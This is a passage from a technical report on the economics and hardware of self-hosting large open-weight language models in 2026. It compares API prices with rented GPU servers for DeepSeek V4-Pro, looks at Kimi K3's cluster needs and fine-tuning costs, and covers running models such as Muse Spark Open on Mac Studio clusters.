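DeepSeek itself charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro until mid-August 2026, TechNode reports. It then more than doubled the price and began charging extra during peak hours. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists output at $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak, and new input at $0.66 off-peak and $1.32 at peak. Peak hours are the working day in Beijing, so customers in the United States would mostly have paid the lower rate.

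If only output tokens are counted, a server rented for $27 an hour matches the off-peak API price when it generates 3,800 tokens per second around the clock, and the peak price at 1,900. Counting only output makes self-hosting look less competitive than it is, because API customers also pay for input, and most applications use far more input than output.

A fairer comparison needs a speed that covers both input and output. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* puts the combined cost at $0.30 per million tokens, for prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, at 50 tokens per second per user. If this assumes the same $1.73 per GPU-hour, each B200 handles about 1,600 tokens per second. Eight of them could then process about 980 million input tokens and generate 123 million output tokens a day. That is probably too high for a single server, since some of the tests used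 several.

Renting the server for that day costs $648. The next table shows what the same work would cost to buy, with no discount for repeated input, and how busy the server must be for renting to be cheaper. The prices for the two other hosts, Relace and Ionstream, come from *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison site's 3 October listing.

| Seller and price | Input, per million | Output, per million | Price of a full day's work | Use at which the server breaks even |
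|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro, peak | $1.32 | $3.96 | $1,786 | 36% of capacity |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro, off-peak | $0.66 | $1.98 | $893 | 73% |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro, before 16 August | $0.435 | $0.87 | $535 | never |
| Relace, V4-Pro | $0.11 | $2.70 | $440 | never |
| Ionstream, V4-Pro | $0.149 | $1.48 | $329 | never |
| DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash, off-peak | about $0.14 | about $0.57 | about $211 | never |

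Renting the server costs less than paying DeepSeek's off-peak price only if the firm generates more than 89 million output tokens a day, with eight times as many input tokens. At the same ratio, a firm that generates five million output tokens a day would pay DeepSeek $36 a day, compared with $648 for the server.

DeepSeek no longer sells V4-Pro. Since 14 September it has sent requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash and billed them at the newer model's rates. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) lists these as 1 yuan per million tokens of new input and 4 yuan per million tokens of output, doubling at peak hours. Even at peak rates, a firm that only wants good answers can therefore use a model that DeepSeek considers better than V4-Pro and pay less than the rent of a fully used server.

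Not every host is cheaper than renting the server. Doubleword charges DeepSeek's old peak prices for immediate answers from V4-Pro, and half as much to customers who will wait up to 24 hours. Large server owners have the clearest advantage. A host whose servers cost $13.84 an hour each, or $332 a day, could cover its hardware costs at Relace's prices by running them at three-quarters of capacity.

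The comparison is harder for agents, which resend their whole history at every step. DeepSeek charged $0.022 off-peak per million tokens that it had already processed, a thirtieth of its price for new input. A self-hosted server can also avoid reprocessing repeated input, but only while the old caches remain in its memory. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* puts the cost of agentic coding on B300s, the B200's successor, at $0.009 per million tokens for the largest owners. The break-even point for agents therefore depends heavily on how much of the input repeats and how well the operator caches it.

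DeepSeek's own service shows how much a large operator can get out of each chip. On 1 December it published figures for V4.1 on Huawei's newer Ascend chips. Each chip produces tokens worth about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, according to *#DeepSeek 新聞* on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. That is roughly $17, or five times the assumed rent of a GPU. The requests averaged 98,000 tokens of input, so much of that value may come from processing input.

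### Idle hours and staff

The break-even figures assume that work arrives evenly, day and night, but most organisations are less busy at night. Even if a firm's staff fill the server completely for ten hours every weekday, they use only 30% of its weekly capacity, which is not enough to break even against DeepSeek's peak price.

The firm could rent the server for just those hours and pay $1,350 a week instead of $4,536. It would then have to load 893 GB of weights every morning and hope the cloud company had a server free. It could also save up work that isn't urgent, such as classifying documents, and run it at night. Hosts also try to fill hours when their chips would otherwise be idle, DeepSeek with off-peak rates and Doubleword with a discount for slow answers.

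SemiAnalysis found that most of the advertised set-ups for V4-Pro on newer GPUs worked without major problems on the day of release, so installation need not take a specialist team. But someone still has to install updates, investigate slow answers and respond when a GPU fails. If this takes one engineer who costs $200,000 a year, the total rises from $648 to about $1,200 a day, which is more than DeepSeek's off-peak price for everything the server could produce. To match DeepSeek's peak price, the server would have to run at two-thirds of capacity around the clock. A backup server would add $237,000 a year.

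A hosting provider spreads the cost of its engineers across thousands of servers and customers. A large company that already runs a cluster for other purposes can do the same, so adding V4-Pro may cost it little beyond the hardware.

### Why organisations self-host at a loss

Some organisations want to control which version of a model they use, and an API gives them little control over this. In DeepSeek's API, the name "deepseek-v4-pro" referred to the preview in April 2026, to V4-Pro-0813 from mid-August and to V4.1-Flash from 14 September. DeepSeek announced the last change four days in advance, when the official V4-Pro had been available for only a month. A hospital that had tested the preview on its own records, or a researcher who had published results with it, would have had to start again.

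Anyone with the weights can keep running the old version indefinitely. vLLM still supports the preview so that people can reproduce earlier results. People can also use a fixed version without hosting it themselves, since 22 hosts were still selling V4-Pro-0813 in early October. But a host can also withdraw a model, and the host decides how to compress and configure it. The listing gives Relace's precision as 4 bits and leaves Ionstream's blank.

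Private data is another reason. Prompts may contain patients' records, unreleased code or a client's secrets, and a customer of DeepSeek's API sends them to a company in China. Machine Herald reports that earlier bans on DeepSeek-R1 were based on privacy and national security. An organisation that runs the weights itself sends no data to DeepSeek. If it rents the server, the data still sits on a cloud company's machine, though many organisations already keep sensitive data in the cloud under contracts that permit it. Organisations that can't keep such data in the cloud have to buy hardware and risk it being out of date in a few years.

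A third group wants to change the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it to follow a company's programming conventions or do a specialised task. Some hosts offer fine-tuning as a service, but only for the models and methods they support. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, uses NVIDIA's free Dynamo software to manage its inference GPUs. NVIDIA says this helps Cognition scale up reinforcement learning, DataCenterNews reports.

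All these users have more to consider than the price of an API. A bank may be willing to pay $600 a day more than DeepSeek would charge if its only alternative is to go without the model.

### What fine-tuning adds to the bill

Inference needs only one copy of the weights, and most of V4-Pro's are stored in 4 bits. Full fine-tuning makes millions of tiny corrections to the weights, which would be lost to rounding at 4 bits, so it needs more precise numbers. It also needs several numbers for each parameter. A common method stores the weight in 16 bits, its latest correction in another 16, a master copy of the weight in 32, and two running averages, which determine the size of the next correction, in 32 each. That adds up to 16 bytes per parameter, compared with half a byte for most parameters during inference.

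For V4-Pro, this comes to about 26 TB, the memory of 143 B200s or 18 servers. Some methods use less memory: Llama 3.1 405B needed about 8 bytes per parameter, and at that rate V4-Pro would need 13 TB, or nine servers. At $27 an hour each, nine to 18 servers cost $5,800 to $11,700 a day. Training also has to store intermediate results for the text being processed, so the real totals are likely to be higher.

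Reinforcement learning is even more demanding because the model has to generate many answers, which the training program scores and uses to update the model, so the operator pays for both inference and training. LMSYS tested this on V4-Flash with 32 GB300s, NVIDIA's most powerful GPUs at the time, and the model's scores on maths problems rose steadily. Renting 32 GPUs would cost about $2,600 a day at the rate assumed for the B200, and GB300s cost more. A well-funded university group could afford a week of such training, but full training of V4-Pro is realistic mainly for large companies, hosts and states.

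Low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of additional weights, is far cheaper. A server with eight B200s has 539 GB of memory left after loading V4-Pro. That may be enough for the additional weights and the intermediate results if the training examples are short and the software can work with DeepSeek's 4-bit format. The server rents for $27 an hour, so an individual could afford an afternoon. V4-Flash might need only two to four GPUs, at $7 to $14 an hour.

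The fine-tuning method also affects the cost of running the finished model. Low-rank adaptation adds only a small file to the original weights, so the result still fits on one server. Full fine-tuning produces a 16-bit model of 3.2 TB, which needs three servers of B200s unless the operator compresses it again. Careless compression can undo some of the improvement from fine-tuning.

Expertise is less of an obstacle than it used to be. V4's architecture was so new that LMSYS had to rebuild most of the basic operations in its training software, and it froze several parts of the model to keep training stable. It then released the software for anyone to use. Each organisation still has to collect good training examples, find a reliable way to score the answers and check that the model hasn't become worse at other tasks.

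## Kimi K3: a model that needs a cluster to serve many users

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. It overtook DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which had been the largest open-weight model for less than three months. A single server with the newest GPUs can hold Kimi K3, but in one test such a server ran short of memory when more than about eight coding agents were working at once. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators.

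### What fills 1.56 terabytes

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters, more than twice as many as V4-Pro. In 92 of the 93 layers, a router sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, and two shared experts handle every token. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 overall trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest proprietary models at the time.

At 4 bits per parameter, the memory rule gives 1.4 TB. The files take 1,561 GB, and AMD (2026) breaks them down by part.

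| Part | Size | Share of the files | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 1,446 GB | 93% | 4 |
| Attention | 72 GB | 5% | 16 |
| Shared experts | 24 GB | 2% | 16 |
| Everything else | 18 GB | 1% | 16 |

The routed experts hold 2.72 trillion of the model's parameters. Each of these parameters takes an average of 4.25 bits rather than 4, because every group of 32 also needs a shared scaling factor. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot used post-training to prepare the model for 4-bit rounding.

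K3 comes mostly compressed to 4 bits, which leaves little for users to compress. A model of its size released at 16 bits would take 5.6 TB, and converting it to 4 bits would save about 4 TB. Converting K3's remaining 16-bit parts to 4 bits would save only 84 GB, or 5%. Larger savings have to come from the experts. Storing them at 2 bits would shrink the files to about 880 GB, small enough for eight H200s, but each number could then take only four values before scaling instead of 16, and Moonshot didn't train the model to work at that precision.

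### Which servers can hold it

Sources disagree about whether one server is enough. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, says that self-hosting "requires 64 or more accelerators". vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) lists eight B300s or eight MI355Xs as the easiest way to run the model. Whether one server is enough depends on how much memory it has.

| Server | Memory | After K3's weights | Servers per copy in published set-ups |
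|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 921 GB short | 4 |
| Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 433 GB short | 2 or 4 |
| Eight B200s | 1,432 GB | 129 GB short | 2 |
| Eight B300s | 2,304 GB | 743 GB left | 1 |
| Eight MI355Xs | 2,304 GB | 743 GB left | 1 |

So three of the five servers are too small, including the H200 and B200 servers, which can hold V4-Pro. The B200 server is only slightly too small, and some online advice wrongly recommends it. In *System requirements?*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one user suggests eight B200s and counts 192 GB for each, but even that total of 1,536 GB is 25 GB less than the weights need.

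Only part of the 743 GB left on the two larger servers is available for caches. Every GPU needs its own copy of some parts of the model, so by AMD's figures eight GPUs load 1,640 GB in all. vLLM's usual safety margin takes another 230 GB, leaving about 430 GB for caches. vLLM's developers write that the model "can barely fit" on NVIDIA's B300 server. AMD has run K3 on eight MI355Xs and checked its answers to 1,319 school maths problems, though with a limit of 16,000 tokens per conversation. AMD calculates that the weights and a single conversation of one million tokens would take 71% of the memory, before overhead.

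K3 also runs on older GPUs, but it needs more of them. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists two servers of H200s as a verified set-up, while NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* uses four. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s, and the model was answering questions eleven minutes after the software started. This contradicts another claim in the Hugging Face discussion, that K3 needs at least 35 H100s. Hyperstack rents 32 H100s for $64 an hour, or about $1,540 a day, which a university department could afford.

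Kimi K3 might be disappointingly slow on H100-generation chips, which include the H200. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that these chips struggle to serve the model to coding agents. It attributes this partly to the model's size and partly to the fact that nobody had tuned the necessary software for these chips.

### When one server fills up

K3 has an unusually small cache for its size. In 69 of its layers, the model keeps a fixed-size summary of the conversation, which it updates with every token. Only the other 24 layers store an entry for each token. At 8 bits per number, those entries come to 13.8 KB per token, so a conversation of a million tokens takes 14.5 GB.

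On a single server, however, the usual way of splitting the model, tensor parallelism, cancels much of this benefit because every GPU keeps a full copy of every cache. The 430 GB of free memory is spread over eight GPUs, and each uses its 54 GB to store the same data, so the server has room for only about 3.9 million tokens. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, reports that a B300 server actually had room for 3.25 million.

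That is less generous when the users are agents. Chen and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of a coding agent, in which the median step had 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output, and the median session had 65 steps. Throughput rose with the number of simultaneous sessions up to about eight. Beyond that, the server had to discard caches that it would soon need again. It could in principle have reused 95% of its cached input, but it reused less than 10%, so it spent most of its time reprocessing old text.

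The model overwrites its fixed-size summary at every token, so the server can't go back to an earlier point in the conversation unless it saved a copy there. vLLM can save a copy at the end of each prompt and at regular intervals, for example every 32,000 tokens. Each copy takes as much memory as the ordinary cache for thousands of tokens, so in practice memory use still grows with the conversation.

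Better software raises the limit. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* describes a method in which each GPU stores a different eighth of every conversation. On eight GB300s, this increased the cache from 1.5 million tokens to 12.2 million. Throughput collapsed at 16 agent sessions with the old method, but was still rising at 48 with the new one, where it reached 541 output tokens per second. That is only 11 per session on average, so an organisation with 48 busy programmers might still want a second server.

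### What 64 accelerators buy

The figure of 64 comes from Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3*, which recommends "supernode configurations with 64 or more accelerators". A supernode is a large group of accelerators that can all exchange data at high speed, such as NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. Moonshot recommends this because inference is more efficient when more chips share a fast network. GMI Cloud overstates this advice when it writes "requires", although its next sentence correctly describes it as a recommendation for production use.

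The extra machines mainly provide room for more conversations. Suppose an operator spreads the experts over 64 B300s, as DeepSeek does with its own models, and gives every GPU a copy of everything else. Each GPU then holds 14 experts per layer, which take 23 GB in total, and about 114 GB of other weights. After the safety margin, 123 GB is left for caches. Each GPU handles different conversations, so no cache is stored twice, and the 64 GPUs together can hold caches for about 570 million tokens.

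That is about 145 times as much as one server fits with tensor parallelism, though it takes eight times as many GPUs. It is about 18 times as much as a server fits when it splits its caches as LMSYS does. Real systems fit less because the summaries and working space also take up memory, but the gap remains large.

K3 also needs bigger batches than earlier models to use its experts efficiently. Each expert handles one token in 56 on average, compared with one in 32 for DeepSeek-V3. An operator would need 14,336 simultaneous conversations to give every expert 256 tokens at once, instead of the 8,192 needed for DeepSeek-V3. Few organisations other than hosts and the largest companies have that many.

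Spreading the experts also adds network traffic, as with DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot limited this traffic by compressing each token's data to half its width before sending it. Chen and colleagues point out that K3 can therefore use twice as many experts per token as Kimi K2 without sending more data. According to vLLM, network bandwidth can still limit the speed for each user when an operator spreads the experts widely. Tensor parallelism gives each user faster answers but serves fewer users.

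So far, the measured benefit of a supernode is much smaller than the difference in cache space. In SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*, whose newest result dates from 21 August, each GPU in a GB300 rack processes 32% more tokens than a B300 in an ordinary server, and the difference is 15% for the previous generation. An organisation with a few dozen users can reasonably ignore Moonshot's advice. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a later version of the deployment notes, still lists eight GB300s as the minimum, though it adds "Multi-node for real production traffic."

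The difference in price is much clearer. Eight GPUs cost about $650 a day and 64 cost about $5,200 a day, or $1.9 million a year. These figures use the $3.40 per GPU-hour assumed for V4-Pro's servers, which is probably too low for B300s.

### How fast it runs

Adding GPUs hardly increases speed when serving one user at a time. vLLM measured 111 tokens per second on eight GB300s and 118 on 16. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens, raised these speeds to 331 and 370. LMSYS reports 113 tokens per second for SGLang without drafting and 423 with it, but does not give the number of GPUs.

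Drafting works best on predictable text. In vLLM's tests, K3 accepted an average of 4.7 tokens per step on code and 2.6 on creative writing. The speedup matters because K3 always reasons before it answers. Generating 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes three minutes at 111 tokens per second and one minute at 331.

Most of the data K3 fetches for a single user comes from the parts Moonshot left at 16 bits. Each token uses only 26 GB of the routed experts but nearly all of the 114 GB outside them. Some of those 114 GB are copied to every GPU, so with eight GPUs, each has to fetch about 27 GB per token. At an MI355X's bandwidth of 8 TB per second, that would limit K3 to about 290 tokens per second without drafting. Quantizing the 16-bit parts would save little memory, but it could more than halve the data fetched and raise that limit, provided the answers stayed as good.

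Small delays take up much of the remaining time. SGLang at first reached 44 tokens per second, because every token required hundreds of tiny operations and repeated exchanges between GPUs. Its developers raised this to 113, mostly by merging these steps.

The next table gives SemiAnalysis' results for serving coding agents to many users, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second. The costs are based on the hourly expenses of the very largest owners.

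| GPU | Tokens per second per GPU | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, in a rack of 72 | 8,047 | $0.080 |
| B300 | 6,083 | $0.10 |
| GB200, in a rack of 72 | 4,579 | $0.11 |
| B200 | 3,976 | $0.12 |
| MI355X | 1,622 | $0.26 |

These totals include both input and output, and most of the input is text that the server has already processed. If output has the same share as in the median step of Chen and colleagues' workload, a B300 writes only about 19 of the 6,083 tokens it handles per second. Eight B300s would write about 150 tokens per second, enough for three agents to write at a time while others wait for their tools or for the server to read their input.

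The MI355X's low score reflects its software as well as the chip. SemiAnalysis found that when the MI355X ran AMD's own serving program instead of vLLM, it beat even the GB300 rack on performance per dollar at some response times.

LMSYS also tested a larger system with 32 GPUs, half for reading prompts and half for writing answers. It processed 2,633 tokens per second per GPU, again counting both input and output. With 40 GPUs, 32 of them for writing, each user could receive more than 86 tokens per second, but the system processed fewer tokens per GPU. These figures aren't comparable with SemiAnalysis's because the total depends strongly on the proportion of repeated input, which takes little compute to process.

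Self-hosting K3 looks better value than self-hosting V4-Pro, because Moonshot's API prices are much higher than DeepSeek's. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. If the cache covers 95% of the input, the median step in the agent workload costs 7 cents. At the speed SemiAnalysis reports, eight B300s could handle about 1,230 such steps an hour, worth $84 at Moonshot's prices. A server that rents for $27 an hour would break even at about a third of capacity, and one that rents for $40 at just under half. A team running several agents day and night might use that much, but one that works office hours probably wouldn't.

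### Fine-tuning on 64 GPUs

A large system is also useful for training K3 further. LMSYS used 64 GB300s to fine-tune the model with low-rank adaptation and reinforcement learning. In 12 hours, its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, rose from 43% to 77%. Part of the gain may have come from learning to write shorter answers, since any answer over 4,096 tokens counted as wrong.

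At $3.40 per GPU-hour, 12 hours on 64 GPUs would cost about $2,600. A university group could pay for that, if it could find 64 linked GPUs to rent for half a day. The system could keep the original weights at 4 bits. Full fine-tuning, by contrast, takes 16 bytes per parameter, so it would need about 45 TB of memory, or 20 B300 servers, not counting working space.

### Cerebras and its 59 wafers

Cerebras, an American company, makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer. Each has 44 GB of on-chip memory, which its processors can reach much faster than a GPU can reach the separate memory beside it. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) uses K3 to explain how the company fits a large model on these chips. The method needs 59 wafers, according to SnipVote's *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026), which offers AI-written summaries of Chieng's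 post.

That number is plausible. K3's weights alone would fill 36 wafers, and 59 wafers have 2.6 TB of memory in total, which leaves about 1 TB for conversations. Each wafer permanently holds part of the model and passes its results to the next. To keep all the wafers busy, the operator has to process many requests at once, each at a different stage.

Chieng gives a speed of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second or more for models of several trillion parameters on Cerebras' system. This is a general figure rather than a measurement of K3, which is only an "illustrative example". If the figure holds for K3, one user would get answers at least twice as fast as in the best GPU tests above.

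Memory limits the number of users here too. Chieng assumes an average request of 256,000 tokens and a cache at 8 bits per number, which comes to about 4 GB per request, including the fixed-size summary. The spare terabyte would hold at most about 250 such requests, and fewer if that memory is unevenly spread across the wafers. Cerebras' approach may suit customers who will pay for speed, but an organisation that can't afford a cluster of GPUs is unlikely to buy 59 wafers.

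### Moonshot runs short

Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions on 19 July because it lacked computing power. K3 had been available on its website, apps and API since mid-July. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) reports that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded Moonshot's projections and were close to the limit of its clusters. The company wrote "Our GPUs are feeling it" in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute*.

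During the suspension, Moonshot reserved its computing power for existing subscribers, whose service was to continue unchanged, according to TechNode (2026). It planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity.

A company can run out of GPUs with a model of any size if enough people want to use it, so the episode is only weak evidence of the minimum hardware K3 needs. It does show that K3's owner, which knew the model better than anyone else, did not have enough GPUs to serve everyone who wanted to pay for it.

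For the first days, Moonshot also had to meet most of the demand alone, because other companies couldn't yet download the weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that opening a model lets its developer benefit from other companies' computing power. Once Moonshot released K3's weights, any host with suitable servers could serve some of the customers Moonshot had turned away.

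### Two other large models

K3 is at the upper end of open-weight models, as is Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, these take 1.2 TB, which in theory fits on eight B200s. But if Alibaba kept as large a share of the model at higher precision as Moonshot did, the files would take about 1.35 TB and leave less free memory than vLLM's safety margin. So in practice Qwen3.8 probably needs the same servers as K3.

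Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has one trillion parameters, which makes it similar in size to Kimi K2.6. Its weights take 500 to 600 GB at 4 bits, so a single server of H200s can hold them with plenty of room for caches. An organisation that can't afford K3's hardware can therefore still choose from other large models. Newer models are not always bigger, either. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash came out six weeks after K3's weights and has a fifth as many parameters.

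## Muse Spark Open and Kimi K2.5: large models on desktop computers

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 and presented it as a model that people could run at home. It has 816 billion parameters, about half as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and fits on two Apple desktop computers. By the end of that month, two machines with the memory Meta specified cost nearly $45,000. Far cheaper computers can produce some output from even larger models, but very slowly. Some small models run on a single gaming card and match the best models of a year earlier on common tests.

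### Two Mac Studios and a terabyte of memory

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters and a maximum conversation length of a million tokens. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), the weights are those of Muse Spark 1.2. The router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, the same proportion as in DeepSeek-V3.

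Meta published the weights in 16-bit and 4-bit versions. *Muse Spark Open* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that Meta recommends at least 2 TB of GPU memory for the 16-bit version and 700 GB for the 4-bit one. Hugging Face tested the 16-bit version on 32 H200s and the 4-bit version on eight B200s.

The desktop version stores each weight in 4 bits. The Mac Studio is a small workstation whose GPU shares the computer's main memory, so with Apple's M5 Ultra chip the GPU can use up to 512 GB, more than six times what an H100 has. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) gives the size of the weights as about 493 GB. That would leave 19 GB on one machine, which Apple considers too little for the working memory, compared with 531 GB across two machines.

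Three Mac Studios with 256 GB of RAM each, or 768 GB in total, should be enough to run Muse Spark Open if the software can split the model three ways. *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (Bell, 2026) tells readers they will need 1 TB, but that is the total for two of the largest machines, not the model's minimum. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* offers a 4-bit copy for llama.cpp, which is an alternative to Apple's software and also runs on ordinary PCs.

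Meta tested the model on Macs with real tasks. The model fixed bugs and added features in an iPhone app, and it operated a video editor, going through footage frame by frame to find the best moments. Meta calls it the first model "in its class" to run on a desktop. Whether that is true depends on what the class includes, because people had already run the larger Kimi models on Macs.

Muse Spark Open's licence is more restrictive than the MIT licence of DeepSeek's V4 models. Meta says its "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some can't. Fernandez advises companies to have a lawyer check their intended use before building on it. For someone experimenting at home, the price of the computers is probably a bigger obstacle than the licence.

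### What the machines cost in late 2026

When Meta released the model, nobody could yet buy the machines Meta named. Apple began taking orders for the 512 GB Mac Studio on 28 October. AppleInsider's *Mac Studio M5 Ultra 512GB RAM upgrade costs $15,500 on its own* (2026) reports that the extra memory costs more than twice as much as the rest of the computer. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* gives a starting price of $22,299 for the whole computer, so two cost at least $44,598.

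Two 512 GB machines would have cost about half as much a year earlier. Geerling's *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* lists one with the older M3 Ultra chip at $11,699, or $23,398 for two. Memory prices have risen sharply since then, and TechRadar calculates that Apple's memory upgrade now costs about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as in 2025. People who bought two of the older machines before the increase can probably run Muse Spark Open too, though more slowly. In Apple's tests with smaller models, the M3 Ultra generated text at about five-eighths of the M5 Ultra's speed.

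Apple's pricing also favours buying more, smaller machines. Two 256 GB models cost $701 less than one 512 GB model (Udinmwen, 2026, *Two 256GB M5 Ultra systems cost $701 less than one 512GB model*), so each costs $10,799. Four of them cost $43,196, slightly less than Meta's pair, and have the same total memory with twice as many processors.

The next table shows which of the models covered so far would fit on M5 Ultra machines, based only on memory. Some of these models may not yet have software that can split them across Macs.

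| Model | Weights | Mac Studios | Price | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 160 GB | One with 256 GB | $10,799 | 96 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | about 276 GB | One with 512 GB | $22,299 | about 236 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 493 GB | Two with 512 GB | $44,598 | 531 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 610 GB | Two with 512 GB | $44,598 | 414 GB |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 893 GB | Two with 512 GB | $44,598 | 131 GB |
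| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | Four with 512 GB | $89,196 | 487 GB |

These Macs provide memory for much less money than data-centre GPUs. At the early-2025 price of $25,000 per H100, $44,598 doesn't quite buy two, which have 160 GB between them. But the two Macs have a combined memory bandwidth of 2.4 TB per second, less than the 3.35 TB per second of a single H100. Sparse models suit this combination of large memory and limited bandwidth because they need a lot of memory but read only a small part of it for each token. Apple also tested Mistral Medium 3.5, a dense model with 128 billion parameters, at 8 bits. It fits easily on one machine, but the bandwidth limits it to 9 tokens per second. Muse Spark Open has over six times as many parameters, and Apple measured it at four times that speed on four machines.

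### How fast they write

Apple reports over 36 tokens per second for Muse Spark Open on four Mac Studios, with 8,192 tokens of context. Meta gives no speed for the two machines it recommends, but it can be estimated.

The maximum speed for a single user depends on how the machines share the work. At the average size of the 4-bit weights, each token requires reading about 25 GB. The simplest method puts half the layers on each machine. The second machine has to wait for the first machine's result, so only one works at a time. The second machine therefore adds memory but no speed, and the maximum is about 47 tokens per second. With tensor parallelism, all the machines work on every layer at once, which raises the maximum to 95 tokens per second for two machines and 190 for four.

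The measured 36 tokens per second is only a fifth of the ceiling for four machines. Doubling the number of machines can at best double the speed, so two machines using the same method should reach at least 18 tokens per second and probably no more than 36. Both speeds are faster than most people read. A task that needs 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 9 to 19 minutes.

Better software might raise these speeds considerably. At 36 tokens per second, each token takes 28 milliseconds, of which fetching the weights takes only about five. The machines also have to exchange results at every layer. Geerling reports that Apple's new direct link between Macs cut the delay for each exchange from 300 microseconds to under 50. With one exchange per layer, the model's 62 layers add at most about three milliseconds. The other 20 must come from arithmetic, reading the cache and software overhead,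 some of which programmers may be able to remove.

### Kimi on Macs and laptops

Tests of trillion-parameter Kimi models on older machines gave similar results. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* used four M3 Ultra machines to run Kimi K2. The cluster generated 25 tokens per second with the direct link and 5 with an ordinary network connection. Apple added the link in an operating system update, so people who already owned several of these Macs got the improvement for free.

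Two machines are nearly as fast. A user's guide on Kimi K2.7 Code's Hugging Face page, *MLX g32 bf16 conversion for TP=2 Mac Studios @20.1 tok/s average*, describes running the model on two M3-generation Mac Studios at an average of 20.1 tokens per second. If the weights are as large as Kimi K2.6's, each machine holds about 305 GB, so both must have 512 GB of memory. At Geerling's prices, the pair would have cost about $23,400.

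| Model | Hardware | Speed ceiling (tokens per second) | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | Four M5 Ultras | 190 | over 36 |
| Kimi K2 | Four M3 Ultras | 102 at 8 bits | 25 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Two M3 Ultras | 84 | 20.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | One M4 Max with 128 GB | depends on the disk | about 1.7 |

The last row requires no special purchase for people who already own a powerful Mac. In March, Willison (2026) described a method that keeps most of a sparse model on disk and loads the experts needed for each token. One person used it to run Kimi K2.5 on a MacBook Pro with 96 GB of memory. That is about a sixth of the size of the model's weights, if they are as large as K2.6's. Someone else then reached about 1.7 tokens per second on a newer chip with 128 GB. Another experimenter ran the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second.

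The speed of 1.7 tokens per second is surprisingly high. Each token needs about 20 GB of weights, so reading them all from disk at that rate would require 33 GB per second, several times what a laptop's disk can deliver. Either the computer already had most of the necessary experts in memory, or the experimenter reduced the number of experts read or compressed them further. Reading fewer experts or compressing them further could make the answers worse, so the speed alone doesn't show how useful the set-up is.

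At 1.7 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes five minutes and 20,000 tokens of reasoning take over three hours. This is fast enough to try the model, run a few private questions overnight or study how it behaves, but too slow for everyday work. The laptop demonstrations mean that more people can get some output from a trillion-parameter model, probably anyone with a high-end laptop, but using one comfortably at home still costs tens of thousands of dollars.

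### Long prompts, many users and many agents

Reading a long prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, and Macs are much slower at this than data-centre GPUs. Willison cites figures from EXO, which makes free software for linking Macs, that put the M3 Ultra at 26 trillion operations per second. Muse Spark Open needs 84 billion operations per token, so one M3 Ultra would take at least five minutes to read a prompt of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Apple found the M5 Ultra up to 4.6 times as fast as the M3 Ultra at reading prompts. Two M5 Ultras could in theory read the same prompt in 35 seconds, while eight H100s could do the arithmetic in less than a second.

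EXO addressed this by adding NVIDIA's DGX Spark to read the prompt and then sending the cache to a Mac to write the answer. The DGX Spark is a small desktop computer that does arithmetic almost four times as fast as the M3 Ultra but has a third of the memory bandwidth. This setup is a desktop version of DeepSeek's separate groups for reading and writing.

A single coding agent should be practical on two M5 Ultras. In the median step that Chen and colleagues recorded, a machine that kept its cache would have only about 7,000 new tokens to process. Processing them would take the Macs at least 2.5 seconds, and generating the 444 output tokens would take another 12 to 25 seconds. A session of 65 such steps would last 16 to 29 minutes. Real sessions would be slower, because Apple measured the generation speed with a much shorter context.

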